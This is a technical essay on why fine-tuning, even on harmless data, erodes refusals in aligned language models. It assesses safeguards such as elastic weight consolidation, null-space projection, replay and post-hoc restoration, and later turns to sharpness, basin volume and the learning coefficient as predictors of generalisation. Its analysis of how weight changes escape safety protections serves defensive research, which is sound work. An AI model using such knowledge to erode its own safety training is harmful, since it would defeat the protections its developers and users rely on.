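Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers often fine-tune the models on other data. Even harmless data can weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several aligned models on only 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent.

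A company that offers fine-tuning would like to predict or prevent such a collapse. The quadratic approximation suggests a way to do both. The company would measure which directions in weight space the refusals depend on, then prevent fine-tuning from moving the weights along them.

### Elastic weight consolidation and null-space projection

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, write it for safety as

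new-task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)².

Here w\* is the vector of aligned weights, Fᵢ is the diagonal entry for weight i in the Fisher matrix computed on safety data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more a weight matters for refusals, the larger the penalty for moving it.

The penalty is another use of the Laplace approximation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the method treats what the model learned from the old task as a prior for the new task, and approximates that prior with a Gaussian around the old optimum. The method therefore assumes that the old training reached a minimum and that the new training stays close to that minimum.

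Keeping only the diagonal causes a further error. Suppose the two-weight network behaves safely when it outputs 1, and it starts at a = b = 1. Both diagonal entries are 1, so with λ = 1 the penalty for changing each weight by t is t², whether the weights move in the same direction or in opposite directions. But the safety loss grows by about 2t² if both weights rise, and by only ½t⁴ if one rises and the other falls.

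Null-space projection removes the part of each update that lies along the sensitive directions, instead of penalising it. If P projects onto those directions, the method replaces each update d with d − Pd. Some versions take the directions from the Fisher matrix and others from the model's internal activations. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) combines projection with a penalty by splitting each update into an alignment-critical part and a remainder, and applying a Fisher penalty to the first part. The paper's reasoning is odd, because it describes refusals as depending on fragile regions of low curvature, where a Fisher penalty is weakest.

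### The argument that unrelated updates are harmless

Some people expect fine-tuning on unrelated data to be safe even without a safeguard. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, state the argument precisely before they attack it. If the new data have nothing to do with safety, we can treat the update as a random direction among n weights. The expected safety loss from a step of length η is then

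η²/(2n) × (the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues).

If a model has a billion weights and its safety loss is sensitive to only ten directions, each with curvature 100, a random step of length 1 raises that loss by 0.0000005 on average.

The calculation is correct, but gradient descent does not choose directions at random. The experiments on safety basins show how much this matters.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

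In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled the change in each layer to the norm of that layer's weights, multiplied it by a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the altered model answered. The share answered, called the attack success rate, stayed near its original level for small changes and then jumped almost like a step. They call the safe region before the jump a safety basin.

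Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE. The score averages 100 minus the attack success rate over changes sampled along three random directions, leaving out any change after which every attack succeeds. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. Because the fully unsafe changes are left out, a basin of any width would score 100 if the attack success rate were exactly 0 inside it and exactly 100 outside. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest developing separate measures of width.

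The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the default system prompt from one version of Mistral cut its score from 74 to 21 without changing its weights.

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict fine-tuning risk without knowing the fine-tuning data. They tested it by fine-tuning two models on small sets of harmful examples. Depending on the size of the set, the attack success rate reached 85 to 95 per cent for Llama 2 and 89 to 97 per cent for Vicuna. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, did slightly better each time, but both models lost nearly all their protection, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

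In a later experiment, by contrast, the model with the higher VISAGE score ended up less safe after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured VISAGE over 100 random directions. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 78.5 and a Llama model with 8 billion scored 67.7. After both had trained on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, attacks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against Qwen and 9.8 per cent against Llama. Qwen also ended up less safe with two other ways of choosing the examples. The researchers calibrated the range of weight changes separately for each model, so the two scores may not be comparable, but a user comparing models would face the same difficulty.

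The choice of examples mattered more than the starting score. Training Qwen on the examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate to 18.4 per cent, while training it on examples with gradients of about median size raised it to only 5.8 per cent. The basin also changed during fine-tuning, with VISAGE falling to 48.8 in the first case and 65.5 in the second. A basin measured before fine-tuning therefore can't be treated as a fixed boundary for the weights.

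### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked how many random directions behave like the few that researchers can plot. For Qwen2.5-7B, they inferred with 99 per cent confidence that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight leaves the refusal score exactly unchanged in more than 90 per cent of random directions.

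If none of 44 randomly drawn directions changes the score, we can say with about 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of all directions would change it. If 10 per cent or more did, the chance of drawing 44 that all left the score alone would be at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent. But this inference covers only directions drawn in the same random way, so it does not extend to fine-tuning, which does not pick its direction that way.

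Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the most damaging change of the same length. Even the smallest step they plotted in that direction destroyed every ability they tested, including refusal. A model can therefore have a wide basin by the random test and still lose its safety behaviour after a small change in the worst direction.

Fine-tuning directions lie in between. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured refusals along the line from the original weights to each one, rescaled to the length of the random noise:

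- Towards the developer's own long-context version, the landscape looked much like the random one.
- Towards a version trained on general instructions from a different source, the basin was narrower and its walls were steeper.
- Towards a version trained briefly on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

Peng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to plot a training path. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path and shows almost none of the movement, so they had to use the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. A forecast can't use that line because it has to be made before fine-tuning, when the final weights are still unknown.

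A basin measured with random noise does give one guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose an operator adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights before each use. If this noisy model refuses with average score p, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance r, its average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Chen and colleagues apply this with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 at r = 0.0038. For comparison, random noise of this size moves 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250, and a single update of the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.00001 moves them about 0.8. The guarantee is valid, but one ordinary training step takes the model far beyond the distance where it is useful.

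Developers may be able to widen the basin. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights at every step. The model lost less ability under both random noise and later fine-tuning than models trained with the ordinary optimiser or with two other methods for finding flat regions. This supports a link between robustness to noise and robustness to fine-tuning, at least for general abilities in a small model.

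### Why a refusal score has a flat floor and steep walls

Part of the basin's shape comes from how researchers score refusals. Each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, so a model can become much less likely to refuse without its score changing.

Suppose the model can start its response with either a refusal or compliance, and always takes the option with the higher score. At distance t from the trained weights, the refusal's score minus the compliance score is 4 − t². The loss is the negative log probability of the refusal.

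| Distance | Refusal's lead | Probability of refusal | Loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | Refuses |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | Refuses |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | 60% | 0.52 | Refuses |
| 2.1 | −0.41 | 40% | 0.92 | Complies |
| 3 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 | Complies |

The answer changes only between distances 1.9 and 2.1, while the loss rises smoothly throughout and has already more than doubled by distance 1. If refusal leads by a similar margin on most harmful prompts, the attack success rate jumps from near 0 to near 100% over a short distance. Where the rate is still flat near 0, its slope and curvature are both zero, so neither can be used to tell how far away the jump is.

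Chen and colleagues confirm that the landscape is smooth when they measure likelihood instead of success. They argue that the basin is not only an effect of thresholds, because inside it the model often words its answers differently while still getting them right. But a judge who accepts different wordings as the same answer is also applying a threshold, so this observation doesn't settle whether thresholds alone produce the basin. An operator can avoid the question by recording the probability of refusal alongside the refusal rate.

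### The alignment instability condition

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why fine-tuning leaves the safe region even when its first step points away from danger. They define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses, and they assume that the aligned model already matches those responses perfectly. The loss is then ½dᵀFd for a small change d, where F is the Fisher matrix on safety data. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

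1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. A small number of eigenvalues of F are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss is initially almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. In symbols, the vector (∇g)g has a component along the sensitive directions, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

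The third part matters because training in very small steps moves the weights by approximately

−tg + ½t²(∇g)g

after time t. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not. Movement along them therefore grows as t², and since the safety loss is quadratic in that movement, it grows as t⁴. Springer and colleagues call this the quartic law.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be 50x², which has a curvature of 100 along x, the sensitive direction, and none along y. Let the fine-tuning loss be y + 0.1xy, where 0.1 is the coupling between the weights. At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning gradient is (0, 1), exactly perpendicular to the sensitive direction. As y falls, the slope of the fine-tuning loss along x becomes negative, so x rises to about 0.05t² after training time t. Doubling the training time from 1 to 2 therefore increases the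 safety loss sixteenfold, from about 0.125 to 2.0.

The error in this example comes from the first-order argument that a harmless first step implies a harmless run. The quadratic approximation is exact because both losses are quadratic, and inserting the true change in x into 50x² gives the right answer. The example also shows that coupling alone doesn't defeat a null-space safeguard. Removing the x component from every update keeps x at zero, but checking only the first gradient allows x to change later.

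A fixed projection fails when the sensitive directions rotate. In the two-weight network, where an output of 1 is again the safe behaviour, the sensitive direction at a = b = 1 is (1, 1), so the projection lets the weights move along (1, −1). The safeguard predicts zero safety loss at both (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0). But at (1.5, 0.5) the sensitive direction has turned by about 27 degrees and the loss is 0.031, and at (2, 0) the loss is 0.5.

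### A counterexample to inevitable collapse

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment under their three conditions as "structurally inevitable", but the same network gives a counterexample. Let the fine-tuning loss be ½(b² − a²) and start at a = b = 1. The gradient is (−1, 1), perpendicular to the sensitive direction (1, 1), and (∇g)g is (1, 1), parallel to it. All three conditions hold, and the quartic law predicts a safety loss of about ½t⁴. But training in very small steps gives a = eᵗ and b = e⁻ᵗ, so ab is always 1. The path therefore follows the curved valley of safe solutions, and the safety loss stays at zero.

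The proof has a gap that allows this. It subtracts an unknown remainder, which can grow as t³, from a term that grows as t⁴. For short times the remainder can be larger, so the result guarantees nothing. An appendix that allows for rotation also requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation, a condition the counterexample violates. Fine-tuning can therefore damage safety through curvature coupling, but the coupling does not prove that it will.

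Springer and colleagues did not measure the exponent or follow the safety loss over training time. They also did not estimate the coupling, which they say would take too much computation. It may take less than they suggest, because the condition needs only one Hessian-vector product, with the gradient as the vector. The dot products of the result with the gradients from a sample of refusals would show how strongly it points into the sensitive directions. Even a measured exponent of four would not identify the cause, because the safety loss in the two-weight network also grows as t⁴ along the straight line (1, −1), without any coupling.

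### Overlap scores and LoRA

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler quantity, the overlap score. They estimated the Fisher matrix F from 100 safe answers, one module at a time and in compressed form. After fine-tuning, they computed the score as dᵀFd, where d is the change in weights. This is the quadratic prediction without the factor of ½. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the averages for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion.

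| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected general instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

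When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous data from the benign data. Bad medical advice had about as much overlap as openly harmful examples, although it contains no harmful requests. The score missed a set of instructions that earlier researchers had picked from an ordinary dataset because they were likely to weaken refusals. School mathematics also had low overlap, yet fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's rating to 3.42.

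Under LoRA, which trains only a small addition to each weight matrix, the overlap score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not describe, or that second-order effects matter more there, but they tested neither explanation. The LoRA runs also made three passes through the data instead of one. This failure matters because many fine-tuning services and users rely on LoRA. The table also contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since two of the Llama runs under LoRA ended slightly less harmful than the original model.

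The score is calculated from the finished weight change, so it cannot serve as a warning before training. A user could still use it to rank several candidate models before running full safety tests. As with any other step, the user can check the prediction against the actual loss on refusals.

### Sensitivity that changes during fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how the Fisher matrix changes. Safety training had lowered its largest eigenvalue on refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then left the middle layers flat or made them flatter, but raised the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in one module of the last layer. On science questions, the same measurement rose by a factor of only 1.2, and accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, far less than refusals did.

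If these figures describe the true sensitivity, elastic weight consolidation would penalise changes to the last layer about eleven times too weakly after 100 examples, because it sets its penalties at the aligned weights, where the eigenvalues are small. Guo and colleagues argue that the last layers route an internal signal of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing.

However, they used the empirical Fisher matrix, with refusals as the labels, and this matrix grows whenever the model becomes less likely to give those labels. In the two-weight network, lowering both weights from 1 to 0.9 raises the empirical Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue from 0 to 0.058, while the true Fisher matrix's falls from 2 to 1.62. The rise in the last layer may therefore result from lost refusals rather than cause them. The fall in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, so the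 location of the change is better evidence than its size.

Other experiments in the same paper support the routing account more directly. Replacing one model's internal activations with the other's showed that the last layer had the largest effect on whether the model leaned towards refusal. A fixed refusal-style opening phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Data that conflicted strongly with safety, data that conflicted little, and random data all did comparable damage, so filtering out conflicting examples would not have helped much.

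One response is to update the penalty during training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does this every 50 steps in a safeguard for models that screen other systems' inputs and outputs. The safeguard penalises changes in activations along chosen directions, weighting directions more heavily where activations are large. The paper calls these weights Fisher information, but the size of an activation doesn't measure how much the output depends on it.

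### Whether safety has directions of its own

All these safeguards assume that fine-tuning can avoid the safety-relevant directions and still learn the new task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained on mathematics problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. This made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping the part inside a random subspace of the same size. Any update along the candidate directions seems to have a large effect.

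The reverse experiment mixed 20 per cent harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the candidate directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy on mathematics, and removing the candidate directions worked no better than removing random ones. This is strong evidence against using weight differences to find a separate safety subspace, but weaker evidence about the Fisher matrix's leading directions, which may not be the same as those found from weight differences.

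The choice of coordinates also affects how well freezing weights preserves refusals. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a Llama 2 model that seemed most important for refusals, then fine-tuned the rest. The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack, was 53.8 per cent with nothing frozen, 34.0 per cent with a tenth of the weights frozen and 18.4 per cent with half of them frozen. It fell to 14.7 per cent when they first rotated each weight matrix to match the activations that harmful prompts and refusals produce, and then froze a tenth of the new coordinates. Freezing combinations of weights thus protects refusals better than freezing single weights, but the remaining attack success is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety and other learning overlap.

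*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a related method, anchoring. It also starts from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, but treats that difference as a safe direction and penalises movement perpendicular to it. The tests used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and fine-tuning data that was between zero and 20 per cent harmful. On average, 21.5 per cent of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.1 per cent with anchoring. Accuracy on the new task was about the same.

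Anchoring can work without a separate safety subspace. Almost every possible update is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the penalty mostly limits how far the weights move overall. Showing that the alignment direction matters would require the method to outperform an equally strong penalty on all movement. The paper's geometric evidence is also hard to interpret. The cosine similarity with the alignment direction was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, but a truly random direction among 7 billion weights should give about 0.00001.

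In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that restricting only the weights or only the activations cannot preserve safety. Their method restricts both, and it resulted in lower harmfulness than the alternatives on four models.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

A developer can also let fine-tuning weaken refusals and repair them afterwards. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) describes a search for a small step that makes harmful answers less likely and hardly affects benign ones. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and H the Hessian of the loss on benign data. For a given second-order increase in the benign loss, the step that most raises the loss on harmful answers is proportional to H⁻¹g, the same product that influence functions use.

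Suppose g is (1, 0.1) and H has curvatures 100 and 0.01 along the two axes. A plain gradient step of (1, 0.1) raises the loss on harmful answers by 1.01 and is predicted to raise the loss on benign data by 50. The step H⁻¹g, which is (0.01, 10), raises the loss on harmful answers by the same amount, but the predicted rise on benign data is only 0.5 because nearly all of the step's length is along the flat axis. However, the quadratic model is least trustworthy for long steps along flat directions, and this direction may be flat only because the benign sample lacks some kinds of input.

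Bach and colleagues limit the danger by rescaling the step and allowing the loss on benign data to rise by at most 0.1. They apply the method to the LoRA weights and approximate the inverse from successive gradients. On 382 harmful requests, the restored models answered between 0 and 3 per cent:

| Model | Restoration | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 8.1% |
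| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5% | 3.4% |

SaLoRA is a projection method that protects refusals during fine-tuning. Its gain was measured by comparing behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the quadratic approximation of the loss was accurate.

The explanation for the gain is less well supported. Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the safety structure intact. Their evidence is that losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across six models, compared with at most 0.55 on benign data. But a correlation doesn't measure a shift that all examples share. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by 3, the correlation would still be perfect, even though the model might no longer refuse. The quick recovery of refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that much of the structure survives.

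Restoring safety doesn't contradict the finding that safety has no subspace of its own. Restoration needs only one step that affects harmful answers more than benign ones, and such a step can exist even when every direction affects both.

### Replaying the safe model's outputs

Alssum and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation with safeguards that keep some safety data. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion weights on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, with and without harmful examples in the mix. The methods they adapted from research on forgetting generally kept attack success rates below those of ordinary fine-tuning, and the best was dark experience replay. It stores harmful prompts together with the aligned model's output scores, and during fine-tuning it adds the penalty

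λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

averaged over the stored prompts.

Near the aligned weights, this penalty resembles the quadratic one, because a small change in the weights changes the scores in proportion. Further away, the two can differ greatly. In the two-weight network, the replay penalty is (ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere in the curved valley and correct outside it, whereas elastic weight consolidation still penalises distance from a = b = 1. Replay also needs no estimate of curvature, which could go out of date when the sensitive directions rotate.

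Peng and colleagues got a similar result with an even simpler method. When they mixed equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, the attack success rate stayed at about 1 per cent or less for both models. But replay and mixing protect behaviour only on prompts like the stored ones, so a provider has to test refusals on kinds of request that were not in the store.

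## Judging generalisation from the sharpness or volume of a basin

A provider can test a model on only a small share of the prompts it will receive, so it would help to predict the model's behaviour on the rest from its trained weights. The usual proposal is to examine the basin, the region of low loss around those weights. The argument is that a network in a wide basin has learned something general and should do about as well on new inputs as on its training data.

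### Why flat minima might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made this argument in 1997. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant.

The simplest version of the argument for flat minima treats the loss on new data as the training loss shifted sideways. If the new minimum is a distance s away along a direction of curvature λ, the loss at the trained weights is ½λs² above the minimum. With a shift of 0.1, that is 0.5 at curvature 100 and 0.005 at curvature 1. But if new data instead tilt the landscape by adding a slope p, the minimum moves by p/λ and the loss at the trained weights is p²/(2λ) above it. With a slope of 1, that is 0.005 at curvature 100 and 0.5 at curvature 1, so the sharp minimum does better. The argument therefore favours flat minima only if the shift is about the same size for sharp and flat minima.

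Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used description length to argue that flat minima generalise better. A weight with curvature λ can move by √(2ε/λ) in either direction before the loss rises by ε, so each weight at a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits. A hundredfold drop in curvature makes the interval ten times wider and saves about 3.3 bits per weight. A network with a short description has less room to store chance patterns in the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also argued that the minimum has to be about equally flat for every weight.

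PAC-Bayes theory turns the idea into a guarantee. It replaces the trained network with a distribution Q over nearby weights and compares Q with a prior P that was fixed before anyone saw the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q and P are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, with Q centred on the trained weights w and P on zero, it equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²). At a flat minimum, σ can be larger before the average training loss rises, and a larger σ tightens the bound. The bound depends as much on the size of the weights as on the flatness.

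Early experiments linked sharper minima to worse generalisation. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Keskar and colleagues observed in 2017 that training with larger batches tended to give sharper minima and larger errors on new data. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 small image classifiers and found that those based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises sharpness, also improved accuracy in many settings. This improvement is weaker evidence for the link than it seems, because penalising a quantity during training can help even if the quantity doesn't predict which finished networks generalise.

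### The same function with different sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the best-known objection, that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. The two-weight network's solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they generalise equally well, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100 respectively. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same kind of rescaling can make any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network as sharp as we like, provided its Hessian isn't zero.

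The objection also applies to volume if we measure the whole connected region. In the two-weight network, the loss is below ε wherever ab is within √(2ε) of 1. For each a, the values of b that satisfy this form an interval of width 2√(2ε)/a, so the region's area up to a = A is proportional to ln A, which grows without limit. Dinh and colleagues prove that ReLU networks have the same property, so by this measure every minimum is infinitely flat.

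*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that PAC-Bayes bounds are more robust, because a rescaling that lowers the sharpness often raises the norm of the weights. This doesn't help in the two-weight network, where the sharpness and the squared norm are both a² + b², so a rescaling that lowers one also lowers the other. Suppose we cap the loss at 1, choose σ so that the noise raises the average loss by 0.01, and have 10,000 examples. The KL term is then about 100 at (1, 1) and 250,000 at (10, 0.1). With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.07 at (1, 1) and 3.5 at (10, 0.1). Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at (10, 0.1).

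Dinh and colleagues show that sharp minima can generalise well, but their argument doesn't show that flat minima can generalise badly. Rescaling can't make a solution arbitrarily flat, since a² + b² is never below 2 when ab = 1. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that flat solutions can generalise badly too, because confident classifiers are flat. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.0066 with respect to the score when the correct class leads by 5, and 0.000045 when it leads by 10. We can therefore make a network that has memorised random labels as flat as we like by scaling up its output scores. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at such solutions, especially with many examples. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even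 when the loss is convex.

Other theorems start from how the optimiser behaves. Training with step size η settles only where the sharpness is below 2/η, so a theorem about all minima below that sharpness would cover every network that such training can produce. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that such a theorem gives no useful guarantee once the flatness threshold is loose enough to include networks that generalise poorly.

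### Tests of scale-invariant sharpness

Adaptive sharpness addresses the rescaling objection by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Scaling the changes this way multiplies row i and column i of the Hessian by |wᵢ|. In the two-weight network, all four entries of the scaled Hessian are 1 wherever ab = 1, so the adaptive sharpness is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharpness predicts test error. They measured the rank correlation between the two, which would be close to 1 if flatter models consistently made fewer errors.

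| Models compared | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction; negative on unusual images |
| 50 BERT language models that differ only in random seed | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how scores are scaled |
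| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 |

The BERT models are the strongest evidence against judging generalisation by sharpness. Their error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, yet sharpness didn't distinguish the better models from the worse ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1 per cent training error, so distance from a minimum can't easily explain why sharpness failed. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks made fewer errors, but this pattern disappeared when the augmentation groups were combined.

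Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Large learning rates give flatter networks and often help when training starts from random weights. But in fine-tuning, large learning rates can destroy useful features the model learned earlier, so the flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unusual images.

They also show that the right measure depends on the data. In their example, the model consists of many two-weight networks side by side, each multiplying its own input by a product β = ab. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |β| values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. For the products (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3 while the maxima are 2 and 1, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The sum is the better guide to generalisation if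 the true rule uses few inputs, and the maximum is better if the rule uses all of them evenly.

Newer work is more positive. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on how unevenly curvature is spread over the eigenvalues, which rescaling doesn't change, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with a measure of complexity. They compared pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and simpler, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between test and training loss. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which this happened, so lower is better. "Curvature" is the sum of the adaptive Hessian's eigenvalues. "Large steps" replaces it with the measured rise in loss when random noise changes each weight by about half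 its size.

| Classifier | Curvature, weight norm | Large steps, weight norm | Curvature, output size | Large steps, output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Vision transformer | 39.8 | 7.0 | 40.6 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |

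Curvature at the trained weights sometimes predicted generalisation no better than guessing. The loss farther from those weights, where the quadratic approximation has probably failed, was usually informative. No measure worked well for the last network. When Cheng and colleagues pooled different architectures and datasets, pairs that used the weight norm often failed, while pairs that used the size of the outputs mostly worked.

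These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues predicted the gap in loss, while Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predicted the error rate. Each mistake adds more loss in a network with large output scores, so output size can predict the loss gap even among networks that make equally many mistakes. Someone deciding whether to trust a model usually cares about the error rate.

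### The volume of a basin

Sharpness reduces the basin to one or two numbers. Its volume takes every direction into account. In the quadratic model, the loss rises by at most ε where ½Σλᵢcᵢ² ≤ ε, with cᵢ the distance moved along eigenvector i. This region is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/λᵢ). For D weights, multiplying the half-axes gives

volume = B × (2ε)^(D/2) / √(λ₁λ₂…λ_D),

where B is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The product under the root is the determinant of the Hessian. If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume.

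Damping makes the volume finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary constant. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives an area of 0.0044 with damping of 0.01 and 0.044 with damping of 0.0001. This reduction in damping multiplies the volume by ten for each flat direction, so by 10^1,000,000 in a network with a million flat directions.

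Bayesian model comparison uses the same formula. The model evidence is the average of e^(−nL(w)) over the prior, where L is the average loss on n examples. In the quadratic model, minus the logarithm of the evidence, also known as the free energy, is

nL(w\*) + (D/2) ln n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

The formula adds a penalty of ½ ln n for each weight, whether or not the data determine it. In the two-weight network, the data determine only the product ab, so the formula counts one weight too many.

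### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the determinant with the rate at which the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls. On the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the loss a² + b² is below 0.0001 inside a circle of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.00008 of the square. The loss a²b² is below 0.0001 wherever |ab| is below 0.01. This cross-shaped region along both axes covers 0.056 of the square, about 700 times as much.

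If we lower the allowed loss a hundredfold, the circle's area also falls a hundredfold, but the cross shrinks only about sevenfold. For small ε, the volume in general follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^k × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent k is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The circle has k = 1 and m = 1. The cross has k = ½ and m = 2, and the extra logarithm makes it shrink sevenfold instead of tenfold.

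At a minimum with no flat directions, k is D/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to k, and one where the loss rises as the fourth power of distance contributes ¼. The Hessian alone can't give k for the cross, because every entry is zero at the origin and the quadratic model therefore predicts an unlimited volume there.

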